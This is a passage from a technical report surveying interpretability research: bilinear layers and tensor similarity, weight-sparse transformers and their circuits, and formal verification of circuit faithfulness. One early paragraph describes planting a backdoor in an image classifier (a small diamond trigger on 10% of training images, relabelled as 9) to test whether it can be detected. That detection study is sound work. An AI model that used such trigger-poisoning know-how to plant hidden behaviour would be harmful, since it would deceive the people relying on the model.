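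The result is weaker for deep networks, because the full table is too large and the published algorithm compares coefficients one layer at a time. A similarity of 1 still proves that two deep networks are equivalent, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both return x₁²x₂², but their first layers have no coefficients in common, so the algorithm gives a similarity of 0.

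Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the measure as a check that two sub-networks follow identical internal logic. For a single layer, however, it compares only the function from inputs to outputs. Applying it to separate parts of a network gives some information about the network's internals.

In their most striking experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They trained a one-layer house-number classifier normally, then continued training with a small black diamond added to 10% of the images and those images labelled 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images remained at 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separated versions of the model saved before the altered images were introduced from those saved after.

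| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and showed which digit it affected. Testing the outputs worked better, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. The experiment also required clean versions of the same network for comparison, which an auditor may not have.

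In other experiments, the measure tracked a classifier as it forgot and relearned a digit. It also showed a small network reorganising its method for modular addition long after it reached perfect accuracy. Across 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no MLPs, it showed sharper transitions during training than other measures did. Real inputs are not normally distributed, but in a toy task the measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. For the ninth, in which one input was always −10, the correlation was 0.61.

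### How much performance bilinear networks lose

Several groups have compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a popular gated layer that keeps its activation function. Abohwo and Mosen (2025) argue in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse. The table gives the loss after training on equal amounts of data.

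| Comparison | Bilinear | Gated ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, filling in missing text | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, simple stories | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, simple stories | 1.907 | 1.902 | 1.904 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, clothing images | 0.567 | 0.532 | 0.361 |

The differences on text are small. In Shazeer's test, the bilinear layer also beat a ReLU layer without a gate, which scored 1.677. Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but the two performed equally well after equal training time. On clothing images, the gap is much larger in loss than in accuracy, which was 84.6% for the bilinear network and 86.8% for SwiGLU. Dooms and colleagues' stacked networks were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, although the accuracy is described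 as equal in their abstract.

These tests changed only the MLPs. Riggs replaced the attention as well, training four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, almost all of it because of the change in attention. But it also had 10% more parameters, and Riggs treated all training steps as equally fast, even though softmax attention ran much faster on existing software. Allowing for factors like these, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better. Smaller models did much worse, possibly because Riggs used training settings tuned for ordinary transformers of that size.

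It may also be possible to convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion makes only the MLPs bilinear, so the model still has softmax attention.

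### Where the exact algebra stops

A transformer's normalisation layers usually divide the activations by their root mean square, which a polynomial cannot represent. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by a single average, which they fold into the weights after training. Riggs maintains that the usual method can also be treated as a tensor network, but hasn't published the argument, and acknowledges that the 500-million-parameter models also normalise the queries and keys, in a step that can't be treated this way. The theorems therefore don't quite apply to the models that came close to ordinary performance. The polynomial also leaves out the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so exact results about the scores don't yet extend to the loss.

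Abohwo and Mosen propose putting an activation function back into the bilinear layer. On images, their layer has a lower loss than a bilinear one and nearly the same leading eigenvectors. But its output no longer equals xᵀQx, so the decomposition becomes an approximation with no proven error bound.

An exact decomposition can also be meaningless to a person. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to represent a single concept. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, and there is no reason the concepts a model uses should be. The decomposition isn't always unique either. For example, x₁² + x₂² can also be written as a different sum of squares, ((x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²)/2. One could instead look for the smallest set of multiplications that explains all of a layer's outputs together. But Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026)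 that even finding how many terms this decomposition needs is NP-hard.

A bilinear layer with 512 inputs also has 131,328 different input pairs to interpret for each output direction, and most of their weights may be nonzero unless training pushes them towards zero. In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026), Riggs recommends bilinear transformers to other researchers as easier to interpret. However, Riggs reports being unable so far to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) and finding even toy algorithmic tasks very hard to reverse-engineer.

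## Transformers with most weights set to zero

A bilinear layer has an exact formula, but the formula may give some weight to every pair of inputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead simplified a nearly standard transformer by forcing most of its weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Setting most weights to zero is meant to discourage superposition. In a dense network, superposition creates connections between features that are only side effects. Researchers call these interference weights. Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights, but at "a terrible cost" in training.

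### Training and pruning

Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The fraction it keeps is the same for every matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training. The algorithm still computes updates for all the weights, so a zero weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough.

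Gao and colleagues also made two smaller changes. In most places in the network, they kept only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. And they added a dense table that gives each possible next token an extra score based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

The models learned from Python code written by other language models. To test them, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations:

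| Type of task | The model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Brackets and strings | which quotation mark closes a string; whether a list ends with one bracket or two; whether a colon or a comma comes next in a dictionary or list; whether a printed string contains a variable |
| Variables | whether a variable is a set or a string (two versions); which name to copy when setting up a class; how to finish swapping two variables |
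| Kinds of statement | *for* or *while*; *else* or *elif*; ordinary or one-line *if*; *lambda* or named function; comparison or assignment (two versions); *with* statement or assignment; *enumerate* or *range*; *while True* or *return True* |
| Other | whether a function's last argument has a default value; whether to open a file for reading or writing; how far to indent after a *for* line |

For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for a small circuit. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, individual entries of the attention vectors, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The algorithm freezes every node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. It then adjusts which nodes to keep, balancing task loss against the number of nodes, until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds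 to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers measure interpretability by circuit size, which is the geometric mean of the number of edges over the 20 tasks. As expected from the hardness results, the search doesn't always find the smallest circuit, and the researchers removed some leftover nodes by hand.

### A circuit that closes strings

One model's circuit for choosing the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The string opens with `("` or `('`, each of which is a single token, and the circuit works in two steps:

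1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and so detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to decide where to look and copies the second neuron's output from there to the final token. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

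Suppose the type neuron gives +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else. If the head puts 97% of its attention on the opening mark, it returns ±0.97. In a much longer string it might put only 60% there and return ±0.6, but the sign would still be right. This idealised circuit therefore produces the correct mark at any length, as long as the text has only one opening mark.

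The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the four components in these steps to the rest of the network. One node is also easy to interpret on ordinary training text, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this node and that not all nodes are as clear.

### A circuit that counts brackets

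Another task is to decide whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`. The model's method depends on a number's size as well as its sign:

1. A detector responds to each opening bracket.
2. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so it returns the detector's average value. This average stands for the depth of nesting.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

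This method is unreliable because the average depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A flat list of 20 tokens with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, so the model correctly writes `]`. A nested list of the same length with two opening brackets has an average of 0.10, so the model correctly writes `]]`. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly write `]`. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake, because it raises the average for a flat list and can lead the model to write `]]`.

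Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input on the unpruned model, and it made both mistakes. The failures on long lists also correlated with the size of the activation that carries the average.

This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the circuit, which researchers usually write after seeing the activations and can adjust until it fits. The prediction concerned inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and it could have been wrong. Predicting behaviour from a mechanism is also what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding.

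However, similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, or small models may be bad at long lists whatever method they use. If the latter is true, the failure alone would be weak evidence about the circuit, and the match with the activation's size would be better evidence.

The explanation also simplifies what the model does. It leaves out 48 neurons in a later MLP layer and a second attention layer that repeats the counting, and it rescales two activations to compensate. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain how the model does a third task, keeping track of whether a variable is a set or a string.

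### Smaller circuits at a higher cost

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given task loss, a sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on the training data. When they deleted a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but raises the model's loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has both lower loss and smaller circuits, because it has more ways to arrange its connections and fewer connections per neuron. Larger models can therefore reach better combinations of capability and circuit size. Training for longer also lowers the loss, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

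The improvement has so far been hard to sustain beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The main practical obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar capability. An appendix explains that graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to compute updates for the zero weights, because any of them might become nonzero again.

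Better software would recover some of this loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately. They therefore don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Instead, they hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the patterns found in them in larger models.

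### Does pruning reveal the model's own method?

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller and some sparse models lacked it.

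Drori then used the pruning algorithm to look for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about a girl with "when". The algorithm found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, so the algorithm must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

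The same problem appeared in a more realistic task. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the right pronoun matches the first name. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model chose correctly 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that relied on it.

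Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and doesn't treat the results as evidence against sparse training itself. The results apply less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The bracket prediction avoids the problem because it was tested on the unpruned model.

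Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which each deleted node can take any value it had on the training data. A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the deleted nodes to switch off. Hadad and colleagues place a similar requirement on substitute values, but ask for a proof.

Counting edges may also make sparse models look simpler than they are. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. They had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which used about 15% of all nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks, so the benefit probably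 depends on training the network under the sparsity constraint from early on. Zhang's models were also much less sparse than OpenAI's.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying single weights in the complete model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The researchers kept the best function and tested it in two ways.

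The first test, recovery, measures how much of the damage disappears when the weight is restored only where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight present only where the description applies. The second test, called inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the description does not apply. A weight passes if its recovery is at least 75%, its inverse is at most 25%, and its description applies to no more than half of the text.

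Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.00004, so recovery is 90%. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.00038, so the inverse is 5%, and the weight passes. Descriptions are limited to half the text because one that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery but explain nothing.

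Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. The table's last column counts only weights whose average score on ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
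| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse model had about six times as many weights that passed the strictest test. This ranking held for all four language models tried as describers, but the percentages changed by up to 30 points, so they aren't a fixed property of the networks.

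Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may have a clear role that the Python functions couldn't express, since these mostly checked one or two neighbouring words and never conditions like "inside an open string". Others may have a duplicate elsewhere in the network, so deleting one copy has little effect. Even when a weight passes, its description specifies only when the weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros, which make up about 99% of the code model, when they say that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation.

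### Bridges to an existing model

Since sparse models take so much compute, they would be more useful if they could explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a bridge between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

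Training rewards accurate translation between the sparse and dense models. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. With L layers there are 2ᴸ possible hybrids, but training covers only those that cross once.

In one test, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quote-type activation as if the string had opened with a single quote, then translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat *return True* like *while True*, had a weaker effect.

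These results suggest that the dense model stores the same information and that the bridge can locate it. They don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit, and no theorem bounds how much the two models can differ. Gao says in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train new interpretable models is a downside of the approach, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

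### Attempts to scale up

The largest of the later sparse models in these studies has about 416 million weights, including those set to zero. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained it to predict steps in simple logical proofs, with up to 90% of its weights at zero. The sparsest version has about 42 million nonzero weights, and the 75% sparse version they studied most closely has about 104 million. But the task is narrow and artificial, and these models are far denser than OpenAI's sparsest. Sheng and Fu also found that whether a sparse and a dense model seemed to share a circuit depended on how they compared them. The overlap in attention heads was high under a fixed rule for breaking ties, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

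Other researchers have made the activations sparse instead of the weights, which takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited each MLP layer to 8 active neurons out of 8,192. A language model could predict when a neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss (guessing gives 50%). The paper estimates that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 doesn't hurt performance if the layer is made 2.3 times as wide. If this held for large models, interpretability would take fairly little extra compute, but the estimate comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories.

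In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues made attention sparser in existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained OLMo-7B further until only 0.44% of its possible attention links between tokens were active, which raised its loss from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. But the weights stayed dense, so the MLP layers are no easier to interpret.

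In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximate each dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. This method works on existing models, and they applied it to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, the small approximation errors added up, so they had to retrain the remaining weights. The resulting circuits had fewer edges than those from competing methods, but they describe an approximation of the original network.

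None of these methods produces a large language model with sparse weights throughout. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes sparse models as still expensive to train and difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### What a zero weight guarantees

A zero weight guarantees that, for every possible input, the neuron receives nothing directly through that connection. This guarantee is about the internal computation, and anyone can check it by looking at the weights. Indirect effects are still possible because the normalisation layers rescale all the activations together. The model also keeps only the largest activations, so whether one is kept depends on the others.

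Fewer connections should also make proofs tighter. Suppose each input to a neuron is uncertain by up to ε, and the squares of the neuron's weights add up to 1. A proof has to allow for all the errors pushing the weighted sum in the same direction. With four equal weights of 1/2, the sum can be off by at most 2ε, but with 2,048 equal weights it can be off by about 45ε. In a deep network, this difference could build up from layer to layer.

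Sparsity doesn't remove the worst-case hardness of explaining networks. The hardness proofs use logical formulas that can be built from two-input gates, so checking a sufficient reason remains coNP-complete for sparse multilayer networks. If trained sparse models are easier to analyse, it will be because training produces simple circuits, which sparsity encourages but doesn't guarantee.

The evidence for OpenAI's circuits comes from ablation on sampled programs, so it guarantees nothing about untested inputs. A proof that the string-closing circuit matches the full model would have to bound, for all inputs in a stated set, the contributions from the 32 edges the circuit leaves out and from every path that bypasses it.

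## Proving that a circuit matches the whole network

For small networks, a verifier can bound everything that a circuit leaves out. A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, and it also searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Researchers mostly use verifiers to check outputs, but Hadad and colleagues found a way to apply them to circuits.

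### How a verifier works

The simplest method is interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and works out how the range changes at each step. A two-neuron network is enough to show how it works and where it fails:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂), output = a + b

On the unit square, this is the maximum network from the start of the report without its unused third neuron, so the output never exceeds 1. Interval propagation gives a weaker result:

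1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b.
3. The output a + b therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but twice as large as necessary. a can equal 1 only when x₂ is 0, and b can equal 1 only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both equal 1. Interval bounds don't account for this dependence between the neurons, and in a deep network the resulting overestimate can grow with every layer.

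Linear bounds keep some of the connection by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Here b equals x₂ exactly, because x₂ is never negative. For a, write t = x₁ − x₂. When t lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is never above the line (t + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. So

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This is better than 2 because the two terms containing x₂ partly cancel. For lower bounds, any line s·t with s between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(t), and a verifier can adjust s for each neuron to make the final bound as tight as possible.

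The remaining slack comes from the neuron a, whose input can be positive or negative. The verifier can remove this slack and complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then a = x₁ − x₂ and the output is x₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then a = 0 and the output is x₂, which is also at most 1.

Branch and bound is the method of computing bounds and splitting into cases wherever they are too loose. A network with 40 undecided neurons could need 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion, but the verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough to settle it. With unlimited time, the search can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network, but in practice it has a time limit, so the answer may be "unknown". When a network has only a few inputs, some verifiers split the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting on neurons.

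### How far verifiers scale

An annual competition tests verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, was developed by a team led from the University of Illinois and uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds and run branch and bound. The best tools all seem to be converging on this design. The table shows how many tasks α,β-CROWN solved on five of the benchmarks, by either a proof or a counterexample.

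| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every task for VGG-16, though some of those tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, but the verifier ran out of time on more than a third of their tasks. Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together and uses softmax, and both operations are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU is.

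The transformer results are hard to generalise from. The designers made the benchmark harder by removing the tasks that a basic method could solve, but they also simplified the networks to two or three layers, replaced the usual normalisation, and trained the models to resist small changes to the image. These models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. No benchmark contained a language model. The closest were two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, which read sentence vectors produced by a separate model that the verifiers didn't analyse.

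Verifiers can also give wrong answers. In one benchmark, all 50 statements were false, and the designers had made many of the counterexamples hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose own team designed this test, found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported that 12 of the statements were true, and CORA, which came fourth, did so for 18. Bugs probably caused these errors. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one machine but failed on another because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

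The competition continued in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the organisers again ran all the tools themselves on standard hardware.

### Stacking a circuit and its network

A standard verifier analyses one network at a time, but checking a circuit means comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the full network and a copy of it into a single model. In the copy, components outside the circuit are held at fixed values, such as zero. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

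Sharing the input makes the bound much tighter. If the network and the circuit both return values between 0 and 1, bounding them separately proves only that they differ by at most 1. Because linear bounds in the stacked model express both outputs in terms of the same inputs, much of what the network and the circuit have in common cancels in the difference between their outputs.

This proves that the circuit is faithful over a region of inputs, but only for one choice of substitute values. To test other substitutes, Hadad and colleagues give the circuit a fixed image x and the full network any image z from a region around x. Extra connections copy activations from the full network into the gaps in the circuit. The verifier then tries to prove that, for every z in the region, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output on x. These substitutes are all values that the network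 can produce, whereas a component may never take the value zero in normal use.

A third version varies the input and the substitutes together. It needs one copy of the network to supply the substitutes, another to give the correct output, and a third to run the circuit.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The circuit should also be small. A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows how their four kinds of minimality differ. It has two yes-or-no inputs and six components, whose values it combines with XOR (⊕). XOR returns 1 if exactly one of two values is 1, so two equal values cancel. The components are:

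- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. Removing a component sets its value to 0. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Circuit | Strongest kind of minimality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | Removing v₁ changes the output, but removing v₆ does not |
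| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | Removing any one changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | No part of this circuit is faithful, but v₁ is a smaller faithful circuit |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | Only the empty circuit is smaller, and it always returns 0 |

The third circuit works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v₁ to v₅ as their example of the weakest kind, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example because v₆ does nothing.

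### When greedy removal works

The stronger kinds of minimality take more checks to establish, and each check is a separate verification problem. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 checks. A greedy algorithm that tests removing each component once takes 72 checks. Repeating the greedy pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take up to 2,628 checks.

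Greedy removal keeps five components of the XOR network when one would be enough. It can remove v₆, but removing any other single component after that changes the output, so it stops. Trying the components in another order or making more passes doesn't help.

The algorithm gets stuck because adding components can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The circuit v₁ returns the right answer, v₁ and v₂ together do not, and adding v₃ corrects the output again. Faithfulness is monotonic if a faithful circuit stays faithful whatever you add to it.

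When faithfulness is monotonic, one greedy pass always gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tested c, the current circuit contained all of C, so it would still have contained C′ after losing c. By monotonicity, it would have been faithful without c, and the algorithm would have removed c. But c is in C, so no such C′ exists.

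Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under two conditions. First, the circuit must match the network for every input in a region Z, while the removed components take activations from any input in a region Z′ that contains Z. Second, if one input in Z′ gives some components certain values, and another input gives other components certain values, then some single input in Z′ must give all of them those values at once.

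The theorem holds because adding a component to the circuit creates no new way for the circuit to fail. Before it is added, the component can take many substitute values, including the value it has for the current input. Once added, it can take only that value.

The second condition is very restrictive. The neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) can each equal 0.5, but never for the same input. Networks with several layers have a worse problem, because the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. You can combine first-layer activations from one input with second-layer activations from another only if the second layer's activations are the same across the whole region. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ordinary deep networks, including the ones in the experiments. Greedy removal may still find subset-minimal circuits in them, but this theorem doesn't prove it. The faithfulness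 guarantee still holds, because the verifier checks faithfulness directly.

One possible fix is to let each removed component vary independently over the range that interval propagation gives for it. A component added to the circuit would then always compute a value within its range, so faithfulness would be monotonic in deep networks too. But the circuit would have to remain faithful under combinations of activations that no input produces, so it would probably have to be larger.

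### A lower bound on circuit size

A subset-minimal circuit may still be much larger than the smallest faithful circuit, which is hard to find in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. If faithfulness is monotonic, a blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network unfaithful.

Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set. Otherwise, removing the blocking set from the full network would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining network would be faithful. Therefore, no faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every known blocking set.

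Suppose a network has four components, A, B, C and D. A is essential, B and C can each do the other's job, and D does nothing. Removing components one at a time shows only that A is a blocking set, so every faithful circuit has at least one component. But A alone fails the verifier's check for faithfulness. Removing pairs shows that B and C together are also a blocking set, which raises the lower bound to two. The circuit of A and B passes the check, so it is provably as small as possible.

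Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so the method would give a lower bound of five components for a faithful circuit, even though v₁ alone is enough.

Hadad and colleagues tried the method on a digit classifier with 34 neurons, removing up to three neurons at a time. There are 6,579 such groups, though the algorithm can skip any group that contains a known blocking set. The checks are independent, so the researchers ran 14 at once. No circuit they found was smaller than its lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. These results are consistent with faithfulness being monotonic for this network but don't prove it, so neither the bounds nor the claims of minimal size are fully established.

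### Certified circuits compared with sampled ones

The main experiments used four small vision networks. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three test images, all from the same class if the task had classes, and ran two versions of the greedy algorithm. The sampling version tested each removal on the three images. The certified version used α,β-CROWN to prove that a removal was safe for every image in a small region around each of the three. Both versions set removed components to zero.

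The components were neurons in the digit classifier and filters in the other networks. A filter is a small detector that the network applies at every position in an image. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network, and the fourth column shows how often a sampled circuit was faithful over the whole region.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit | Faithful over the region | Certified circuit | Time, sampled and certified |
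|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s, 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s, 991 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s, 612 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s, 180 s |

The certified circuits were faithful over the region in 100% of cases, as their construction guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, but on CIFAR-10 they took about 13,000 times as long to find. Each verification query was limited to 45 seconds of branch and bound. If the verifier can't prove in that time that a component is unnecessary, the algorithm must keep it, so some certified circuits may be larger than they need to be.

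The sampled circuits' failures show that agreement on a few images is weak evidence of agreement on slightly altered versions of them. But the comparison understates how well sampling can work, because the algorithm tested only the three original images. A researcher could also test thousands of altered versions, or search for one on which the circuit and the network disagree. These tests would not guarantee a match, but they would probably catch many of the failures with far less computation than a proof requires.

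Results were similar when the substitute values varied instead of the input. On CIFAR-10, circuits found with zeros as substitutes passed the stricter test in 46.4% of cases, and circuits found with average activations passed in 33.3%. These percentages exclude the 31% of cases for this network in which the verifier ran out of time. Certified circuits took about 5,400 seconds each and contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they left out very little of the network.

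### What the certificates leave open

The certificates cover only very small changes to each image. On CIFAR-10, each input value could change by at most 0.015, which is almost invisible. A certificate for three photographs of birds therefore covers those photographs and near-copies of them, and doesn't prove that the circuit recognises birds in general.

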